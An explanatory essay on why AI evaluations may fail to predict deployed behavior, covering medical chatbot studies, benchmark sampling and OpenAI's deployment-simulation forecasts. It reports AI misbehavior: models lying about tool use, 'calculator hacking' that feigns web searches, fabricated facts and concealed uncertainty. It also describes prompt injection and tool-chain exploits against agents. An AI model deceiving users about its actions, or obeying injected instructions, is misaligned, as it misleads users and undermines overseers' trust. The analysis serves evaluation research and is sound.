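*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference users make. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Each group supplied 600 responses.

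When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

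Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below the 95% when the models were given the full scenario. Participants then left many of these conditions out of their answers. Judging by the figures, a relevant condition reached the final answer in at most about half of the conversations where one came up.

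Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Across the whole study, the models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had accepted every suggestion.

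A doctor's written scenario and a patient's first message are different cases, even if they describe the same illness. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between them the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In an older study the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

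A model's answer can also depend on who appears to be asking. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites a test in which all five models gave less information about a clinical case when the question seemed to come from a patient rather than a physician.

Two kinds of test without human participants would not have predicted the results of the UK experiment. On multiple-choice exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their human users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

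### How much depends on the user

This gap is probably a different size with current chatbots. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, with models that are now far out of date, and the participants were acting out scenarios for £2.25 each rather than making decisions about real symptoms.

Other users have done much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with access to a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 clinicians and an AI system assessed cases separately, after which the system wrote a comparison of the two opinions. The clinicians averaged 82% or 85%, depending on who went first. With their usual resources they averaged 75%, and the AI alone averaged 90%. Medical training presumably helped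 both the students and the clinicians know what to tell the model and which suggestions to believe.

The instructions given to the model also matter. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots built on the same model among 802 American adults. Both clinicians and participants rated the chatbot that followed a structured workflow higher than the one with minimal instructions.

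But good answers do not guarantee better health. In 16 Kenyan clinics, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians used a language model and 2.0% of the others, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The adjusted estimate suggested a benefit but was also compatible with no effect.

In drug-trial terms, the user's training and the chatbot's design are effect modifiers. Evaluators can adjust for them as in drug trials, but they need participants from each kind of user and must know who the users will be.

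*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) extends the argument beyond medicine with 28 deployments, in fields such as education, software and law, where systems were not as useful in practice as their good benchmark results suggested. The paper gives no method for selecting the cases, and some of the systems are not generative AI, so the collection can't show how common the problem is.

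Also, not all 28 are failures of exchangeability. About 40% of the completions from Copilot, a coding assistant, contained a known type of security weakness. Tests of whether code runs do not measure such weaknesses, but evaluators could have found them in the same test cases by looking for them. IBM's Watson for Oncology is a better example of a failure of exchangeability. Its developers relied on a small number of synthetic cases and one institution's treatment preferences, and clinicians reportedly judged some of its recommendations "unsafe and incorrect".

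Mondal and Bhardwaj also include cases in which the user may change over time. They cite evidence that programmers who rely heavily on AI assistants become less able to solve problems alone. If so, a model that keeps making the same mistakes could do more damage after a year, because its users would catch fewer of them.

### Tools and their combinations

Each connector or permission gives a model an affordance (something it can do in that setting) that the test may have lacked. A model can get the same affordance in several ways. Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser if the user supplies a login, or through a tool that runs code if the user supplies an access token. An evaluator who checks only whether the Drive tool is on could miss the other two ways.

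Combinations multiply quickly. With 20 tools there are

$$\binom{20}{2} = 190 \text{ pairs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{20}{3} = 1{,}140 \text{ triples},$$

and a twenty-first tool adds another 20 pairs and 190 triples. If evaluators spread 3,000 tests evenly over the pairs, each pair would get about 16. Sixteen clean tests leave room, at 95% confidence, for a pair to fail about one time in six.

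Most pairs of tools probably don't need tests of their own. Suppose a calendar tool fails in 1% of tasks and a currency converter in 0.5%. If neither affects how the other works or how the model uses it, a task that needs both should fail about 1.5% of the time, and evaluators can work this out from separate tests. Testing tools together matters when one depends on something another has produced or changed, such as a file, a login or a setting.

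Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, searched for such dependencies among 90,200 agent tools. For example, a tool that saves files and a tool that runs commands can each have sensible safety checks and still allow together what the checks were meant to prevent. Of the 27,123 possible security flaws their software reported, 31% involved a chain of tools. This is a share of reports, not an estimate of how many tools are unsafe.

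The researchers examined 20 of the chain reports by hand and confirmed 19. They could not reproduce the harm in any of the 19 by running only the last tool in the chain, so testing that tool alone would have missed it. They considered only chains of tools from a single server, the program that makes a set of tools available to an agent. A user who connects several servers creates further combinations.

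Language models make it harder to rule out interactions between tools. Engineers can often show that two ordinary programs share no data, but in an agent, the text that one tool returns can influence what the model does with every other tool. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. A tool for reading web pages may therefore interact with a tool for sending money, even though the two programs are not connected.

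Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* reduces this problem to three properties. Until there is a reliable defense against prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of the following in any session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. Twenty tools can form more than a million sets, but an operator who follows the rule only has to check whether a set provides all three. The rule addresses attacks, not ordinary mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted files and has permission to delete them complies with the rule but may still delete the wrong ones.

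*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most failures in ordinary software and that nearly all failures involve six at most. If agents followed the same pattern, testing could require few combinations of tools. With 20 tools, eight well-chosen sets are enough for each of the 190 pairs to occur with both tools on, with both off, and with either one on alone. But the model may not use every tool it is given, so each set would still need many tasks. The pattern also may not hold for agents, because an agent's next step can depend on everything its tools have returned so far.

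Averages over several models are also not a safe reason to ignore a particular combination of model and scaffold, the software that organizes a model's work into steps. Gringras ran six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because it split questions into parts and dropped the multiple-choice options.

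On a benchmark that measures whether models tell users what they want to hear, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The change in question format caused some of these shifts, so the scores may exaggerate any difference in how safe the models are. They still support Gringras's advice to test each configuration separately.

### How release changes the cases

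Releasing a model can change the conditions it faces. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Suppose a bank's records show that 10% of a group of borrowers default, and its model correctly predicts 10%. The bank then charges the group more interest because of the prediction, and defaults rise to 13%. No test on the old records could have revealed the error, because the bank's response to the prediction caused it.

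Formally, let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results from deploying it. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the loss on case $Z$, say 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure rate in use is the "performative risk",

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Before release, a company can at best test the new model on cases that arose while people were using an earlier one, with weights $\theta'$. This measures

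$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta')}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The model is the same in both expressions, and any difference between them comes from the cases.

The theory assumes that deploying the same model at different times produces the same distribution. If so, a company that kept the weights fixed would face a single distribution shift, at release. It could then test the model on a new sample of cases and rely on the result for as long as the model stayed in use.

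People probably adapt gradually, since WildChat users settled into their phrasing over several sessions and experienced Claude users succeeded slightly more often than newcomers. Cases can therefore keep changing, sometimes for the better, while $\theta$ stays the same.

Much of the theory is about whether repeated retraining eventually converges. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that it can, even when a model strongly influences its data, if part of the signal remains stable. This result is little help to a company that does not retrain its model, which has to keep measuring the deployed system instead.

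Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic adaptation, such as loan applicants changing their applications to get a better score, as a special case. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that their approach relies on assumptions about how smoothly cases respond and does not model what people want. Perdomo and colleagues' main results require that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the cases. Hostile users may violate this requirement, because a small change that opens one new weakness can attract many people who want to exploit it.

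A low failure rate on ordinary requests offers little protection against someone who is looking for failures. If 0.1% of inputs fail, a person who tries 3,000 of them independently has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Evaluators use the same calculation to infer an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate from 3,000 tests without a failure. A skilled attacker will need fewer attempts, since each refusal may help them choose the next one.

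The attacker can then repeat the successful input or publish it. Suppose an input that always causes the system to fail makes up one request in a million. If it spreads to one request in 1,000, it will add about 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, as much as the evaluators' entire bound.

Websites have also begun to change in response to agents. Google searched an archive of the public web for text written to influence AI systems and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The increase may be from a low base, and Google saw no sign of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. SecurityWeek reports that the search also found pranks, attempts to keep agents away, search engine optimization and helpful guidance. An agent tested on web pages saved before such text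 became common would have encountered less of it, including the helpful guidance, than it would in deployment.

### The comparison with drug interactions

Medicine has a similar problem with combinations. Ten drugs form 45 pairs, and trials have tested only some of the possible pairs and very few larger combinations. Doctors manage partly by knowing how the drugs work, so they can expect trouble from spironolactone, ACE inhibitors and potassium supplements together without a trial of that combination. Asking which tools share files or permissions is the same kind of reasoning. In both fields, such knowledge helps only if someone applies it, which did not always happen in Ontario.

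The comparison is weaker where the model makes choices. An agent decides which tools to use and in what order, sometimes differently for the same request, whereas a drug does not select the patient's other medicines. Drugs also interact through a limited number of processes in the body, many of which pharmacologists have studied for decades. Text from one tool can affect the use of another in far more ways.

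Antibiotics are a closer comparison for a system with hostile users than most drug interactions, which do not change as a result of a drug's approval. As more people take an antibiotic, resistant bacteria spread, and the drug cures fewer infections than it did in its trials. Doctors therefore test bacteria from current patients before relying on the drug for a serious infection.

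## What broad evaluation suites can represent

Developers of general-purpose models can't test every combination of task, user and tool, so they test many kinds of task and assume these represent the rest. If the tests find no failures, how far that result extends to other tasks depends on how evaluators chose the prompts and whether the model's failures are scattered or clustered.

### How evaluators assemble a suite

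Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 43% included new items written by hand, 43% reused data from existing benchmarks, 38% took items from exams and other existing material, and 31% included items generated by language models. Many combined several of these sources. Only 17% used any random sampling and 7% used it exclusively, while 12% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get.

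Even a random sample represents only the collection it comes from. In one benchmark, models must rewrite informal passages in academic prose. The passages were sampled from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. The result may hold for other passages from that source, but users' passages may differ. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

A benchmark drawn from a convenient source can have unintended gaps. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues point out that a good score on AIME would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

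The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, not companies' internal tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that internal tests often differ from ordinary use in another way, because developers choose prompts for being difficult, severe or adversarial.

A large suite can also test only a narrow range of abilities or difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) combined 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, but only around 300 involved reasoning about what other people think. Three benchmarks devoted to reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Repeating such a test will not expose the gap, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while consistently leaving out part of what it should measure (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

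No evaluation suite can cover every task, because users can combine tasks in arbitrary ways, such as solving an equation through a Latin poem. Burden (2024) observes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the number of tests needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks vary. Ten features with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations. Evaluators could ignore most of these if they knew which features affect failure.

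### Fifty families with a thousand prompts each

Suppose a suite contains 50 families of tasks, such as summarizing contracts or planning trips, with 1,000 prompts each, and the model fails on none of them. If all 50,000 prompts were independent draws from later use, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3/50,000, or 0.006%.

But failures may cluster by family. A model that misreads one table with merged cells will probably misread many others, so 1,000 prompts about such tables may teach evaluators little more than a few dozen would. Call a family failure-prone if the model fails on at least 0.3% of its prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 95% chance of revealing such a family. The suite has then examined 50 families and found none that is failure-prone. For a claim about families that the suite left out, the sample size is 50, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is

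$$1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%,$$

or roughly 3/50. Up to about 6% of new families could be failure-prone. Writing 10,000 prompts for each family instead of 1,000 would leave this figure where it is.

Evaluators could spread the same 50,000 prompts over 500 families, with 100 in each. If they found no failures, the upper bound on the share of failure-prone families would fall to about 0.6%. But the tests would be less sensitive within each family, because 100 prompts give evaluators a 95% chance of seeing a failure only if the model fails on at least about 3% of that family's prompts. Bean, Kearns and colleagues likewise recommend better sampling over larger test sets, since a small, well-designed set can support a claim better than a large one.

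The example assumes that a family is either sound or failure-prone, but real clustering is usually partial. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent observations that a clustered sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts, $m$ the number in each family, and $\rho$ the correlation between outcomes within a family. With $\rho = 0$ the suite is worth 50,000 prompts, and with $\rho = 1$ it is worth 50. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces it to about 500. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is a rough guide when there are no failures. A suite without failures also gives evaluators no way to estimate $\rho$. They have to borrow a value from earlier models or from tests that produced some failures.

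The same problem arises with individual questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included. The second figure is more uncertain, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. NIST's summary of this work, *New Report*, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, but their success varied more from one question to another. On questions about whether arguments were logically valid, the pattern was the reverse. Evaluators would therefore learn more from ten new table questions than from asking the same one ten times.

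The 6% bound also requires the families themselves to be exchangeable, with each other and with later families. Drawing the families at random from a list of those in use would support this assumption. Evaluators more often pick families they know about and can grade, whereas new families may appear because a product has gained a new ability. Suppose a fifth of new families require the model to remember earlier sessions, and none of the 50 tested families did. The bound then applies at most to the other four-fifths, so up to about 25% of all new families could be failure-prone.

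The bound also depends on how evaluators divide the families. If they split their 50 families into 500 smaller ones, they could report a bound of 0.6% without running another test, but that would be justified only if the smaller families failed independently. The bound is on the share of families that fail, not the share of requests, so a single failure-prone family could affect a large share of use if it became popular.

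### Whether success on one unfamiliar test carries over to another

Fewer families would be enough if models that did well on one unfamiliar kind of test reliably did well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned open models from the OPT and OLMo2 series on at most 128 examples from one dataset, and measured accuracy on that dataset and seven others at intervals during training.

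Accuracy on the other datasets tends to rise as a model gets better at the one it is learning, which would make the scores correlate even if nothing more specific carried over. The researchers therefore predicted each unfamiliar score from the familiar one and kept the difference,

$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is accuracy on the familiar dataset at point $t$ in training, $s_t^d$ is accuracy on unfamiliar dataset $d$, and $f^d$ is the fitted prediction. They then correlated these differences between pairs of datasets. A positive correlation means that when a model did better than expected on one dataset, it usually did better than expected on the other.

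No general pattern emerged. Two datasets could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models. The choice of test set could also change which model looked better. After training on the same dataset, the largest OPT model scored 77% on the SciTail test set and 50%, no better than chance, on PAWS, while the largest OLMo2 model scored 61% on SciTail and 70% on PAWS.

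The study covers a single task, and its models had at most 32 billion parameters and are now far out of date. Some of the unfamiliar datasets were also designed to make models fail. The study measured the correlations as the models' weights changed during training, but a deployed model's weights may stay fixed. Because the method removes whatever the familiar score can predict, it doesn't show how much of a model's success comes from general ability. The study is a good reason not to let one unfamiliar test set stand for the rest, but it doesn't show that no ability carries over between test sets.

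### Predicting success from an item's demands

Zhou and colleagues had more success by rating individual items on common scales. They wrote 18 rubrics for an item's demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, or the amount of material to get through. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. A language model applied the rubrics to all 16,108 items.

A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability there is only 2. To make their predictions, the researchers instead trained a separate statistical program for each model on its past successes and failures, using each item's 18 demands and a rating of how hard its answer was to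 guess.

They tested the method on 15 models, the most capable of which was OpenAI's o1. One measure of accuracy is how often the program gives a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong, which guessing would do half the time. The program did so for 84% of such pairs when the new items came from familiar tasks, 81% when it had seen no items from the task, and 75% when it had seen none from the benchmark. These averages give more weight to the more accurate models. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on unfamiliar tasks.

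This method relies on conditional exchangeability among items with the same demands. The demands serve the same purpose as patients' recorded characteristics in a drug trial. The drop from 84% to 75% is a sign that the assumption holds less well, or that overlap is poorer, as the items become less familiar. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the benchmarks, which left out many combinations of demands and contained few extremely difficult items. They expect better coverage to restore the accuracy, but did not test this. The drop was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the result may be less reassuring for current models than the average implies.

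The findings on carry-over are compatible, because much of a model's success can depend on how demanding an item is while the remaining differences between test sets follow no simple pattern. Those differences can matter a great deal for assurance. On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. Predictions this accurate can help a company choose between models for a job, but the average error is 40 times a 0.1% bound on failures.

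The method also predicts whether a model *can* answer correctly. Some failures depend more on what a model tends to do, such as deleting files without asking when it could ask first. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring such propensities as well as capabilities.

### What a suite has to document

The evidence a suite must provide depends on the claim it is used to support. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Performance on textbook questions can be measured directly, and the Olympiad problems use related techniques. The same score supports the claim about expert reasoning much less well,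 because that is an abstract ability with many other components.

One framework lists five kinds of validity to check: external validity, content validity (whether the items cover the relevant cases), agreement with an accepted standard, whether the test measures the intended ability, and the consequences of using it. A test that falls short on some of these can still support a narrower claim, so it is more useful to identify which claims a benchmark supports than to call it simply valid or invalid. For policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* reduces the approach to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

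Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, focus more on what happens after the first result. Drawing on fields such as medicine and car safety, they argue that tests should track performance in real use, that evaluators should keep revising them, and that institutions should support the work. For example, monitoring might reveal that a model's code runs correctly but that users often misunderstand it, and evaluators could then add a test of readability. Correcting mismatches between tests and use over time is sensible for an open-ended product, but it offers little protection against the first failures of a new kind.

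RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is more procedural. It groups practices for evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI) into four stages (design, implementation, execution and documentation). The practices aim for internal validity (the result is sound for the test itself), external validity and reproducibility. An earlier proposal, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), lists measures that may improve external validity, such as defining the risk clearly and consulting experts in the field. For red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures, it suggests recording how evaluators found and vetted the experts, and how much access to the model they had.

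For the suite of 50 families, these proposals imply that evaluators would report the number of prompts, how they found the families, which ones they left out, how they chose prompts within each, and what tools and instructions the model had. They would also say which later uses they think the result applies to, and why. A customer with an unusual task could then see that it fell outside the suite, much as a doctor could compare a patient's potassium level with the limit in the spironolactone trial.

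Documentation lets readers criticize the premise, but it doesn't make the families exchangeable. Evidence on whether they are exchangeable remains uncommon. Of the papers Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed, 53% offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

### Stress tests and representative samples

A stress test uses inputs that seem likely to cause failures, while a representative sample contains inputs in about the proportions in which they occur. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* and found that the right choice between typical and adversarial inputs depends on the purpose of the evaluation. One failure in a stress test refutes the claim that a system never fails in that way. Estimating how often it fails requires a representative sample or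 a known way of weighting the results.

Suppose red-teamers write 1,000 prompts and the model fails on 200. The 20% failure rate describes their prompts. If similar prompts fail at the same rate in deployment, they add 0.002 percentage points to the overall failure rate when they make up one in 10,000 requests, and 0.2 points when they make up one in 100. The red-team result would be the same in both cases. A random sample of 3,000 requests would probably contain no such prompts in the first case and about 30 in the second, but it would provide little evidence about the worst behavior a determined user could provoke. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a separate method for estimating how often undesired behaviors occur, which the company uses alongside targeted tests and red-teaming.

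Difficult inputs can help estimate how often a model fails if evaluators draw them at random from a defined group. Suppose 2% of requests concern medicine doses, and the model fails on ten of 1,000 such requests chosen at random. These requests then add about 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A red-teamer who rewrites one prompt until the model fails has found a real weakness, but the number of attempts doesn't measure how often that failure would occur in ordinary use.

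Passing a hard test does not show that a model is safe on easier requests, because language models' failures do not reliably become more common as tasks get harder for people. Zhou and colleagues note that these models may solve very challenging university mathematics problems and still get basic arithmetic wrong. Burden raises a similar puzzle about a chess program that could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur.

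Comparisons between models can also mislead if evaluators build a stress test from an earlier model's mistakes. Suppose an old model and its replacement each fail on 1% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a suite of only the requests that the old model failed, the old model fails every time and the new one about 1% of the time, even though the two models are equally reliable in deployment.

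## What sampled deployment traffic can represent

A company whose chatbot is already in use can draw on millions of test cases from its users instead of inventing them. OpenAI does this in a test it calls deployment simulation. Before releasing a new model, it takes recent conversations with the current model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often that reply is bad. The cases appear in the same proportions as in users' conversations, so evaluators don't have to list the kinds of tasks or guess how common each one is.

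### How OpenAI replays conversations

The procedure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts by randomly sampling user messages from recent conversations. Researchers cut each conversation off after the sampled message, and the candidate model writes the next reply in a setting as close to the real product as they can make it. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking yet. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, then finalize the instructions for a language model that grades the replies. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

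Write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the rate of misbehavior $c$ when model $X$ answers conversations recorded with model $Y$, and $r_c(X)$ for the rate once $X$ is in use. The forecast is

$$r_c(X) \approx r_c(X \to Y).$$

In the terms of performative prediction, this tests the new model, $X$, on cases that an earlier model, $Y$, brought about. The forecast will be accurate if people's conversations with $Y$ are exchangeable with their later conversations with $X$ as far as $X$'s misbehavior is concerned, and if $X$ acts in the replay as it would in the product.

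Two models can answer exactly the same conversation, so comparing them requires no random assignment. In a drug trial, a patient usually gets either the drug or the placebo, and investigators never learn how that patient would have fared on the other. The conversations are also a random sample of a known population, which few trials achieve, and a company can replay them by the million. But each replay ends after one reply, so it doesn't show how that reply would have affected the rest of the conversation.

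The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, for which the researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven categories involved disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as lying about tools.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, but then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the final forecasts were still blind to the outcomes.

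### Forecasts and real rates

OpenAI already had a test built from difficult prompts, real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons across the three forecast releases. In 13 comparisons, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

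Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremism. Neither the old model nor the new one had failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without these three comparisons, the simulation would be right in nine out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. In the 14 comparisons where the real rate changed less, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine. Large changes matter most to a company deciding on a release, but nobody knows before release which changes will be large. The totals for all 27 comparisons, 20 right for the simulation and 16 for the difficult prompts, are therefore a better guide to how far to trust the direction of a new forecast.

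The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, which would mean forecasting about 7 or 15 cases per 100,000 replies when the real number is 10. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are more than a hundred times as common as others, and a forecast can score well just by ranking them correctly. Based on the study's published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the real rates across the 20 categories is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that every rate would stay as it was with GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

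The researchers' formal test led to a similar result. If $K$ of $N$ real replies show a misbehavior and the forecast rate was $p$, the forecast's score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big),$$

which is lower the more probable the forecast made the observed count. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly worse average, so the study doesn't support the hypothesis that it beats the assumption of unchanged rates overall.

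A few common behaviors largely determine this average. Lying about tools rose from 65 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, close to the simulation's forecast of 198. Fabricated facts rose from 268 to 322, but the simulation had forecast only 127.

The simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. Assuming no change gives small errors when rates change little, but it gives a company no warning that a release will make something worse. The simulation did give such warnings, and some were correct.

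The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The real rate with GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the simulation forecast a steep fall when the rate tripled.

The same behavior also provides the best evidence for the audit. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that auditing replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. The behavior was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misbehavior they knew of in that period, so the audit's success rests on one case.

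The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. The researchers conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects anything that happens at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and the main evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking.

### Where the largest errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people's conversations have changed or because the replay differs from the real product. The researchers separated these causes by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. For any category,

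$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the full error of the forecast. In $r(5.4 \to 5.2)/r(5.4 \to 5.4)$, the numerator and denominator use the same model and replay environment, so only the conversations differ. In $r(5.4 \to 5.4)/r(5.4)$, the conversations come from the same deployment, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the environment. The two errors can cancel, so the forecast will look perfect if older conversations double the rate of a misbehavior and the replay halves it.

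The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect replay, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from the real product's, which they have since corrected.

This result is fairly good support for the premise of exchangeability, because people's conversations with GPT-5.2 in December and January were a tolerable guide to their conversations with GPT-5.4 in March, at least for these 20 kinds of misbehavior. The replay failed because the model behaved differently when given the same words in a different setting.

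The 2.5-fold figure should be treated with caution because it comes from a single pair of similar models, and because the researchers could measure the effect of the conversations only inside the faulty replay. If the replay suppressed calculator hacking almost entirely, comparing two replays would reveal little about how new conversations affected it. A 2.5-fold error would turn a claimed failure rate of 0.1% into 0.25%, which would be acceptable for only some uses.

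Misbehavior rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical category, they varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes occurred between models. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of the variation. The researchers suggest replaying the most recent conversations rather than older ones spanning a long period.

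OpenAI has also used the method in its system cards, the safety reports that it publishes with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, acknowledges that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. To forecast changes in the card for GPT-5.6, published in July, OpenAI compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, as the original study had done to predict the direction of changes. If the replay multiplies the true rate by the same factor $b$ for each model, then

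$$\frac{b\, r_{\text{new}}}{b\, r_{\text{old}}} = \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}},$$

and the bias disappears from the forecast change. This works only if $b$ really is the same for both models, which is doubtful if the new one uses its tools differently. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior such as concealing uncertainty.

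In the July card, OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation so much that the old forecasts and the new measurements were no longer comparable. To build a record of successful forecasts, a company has to keep running the old measuring procedure alongside the improved one.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and the results of earlier commands. A company cannot restore all of these to their earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' replies.

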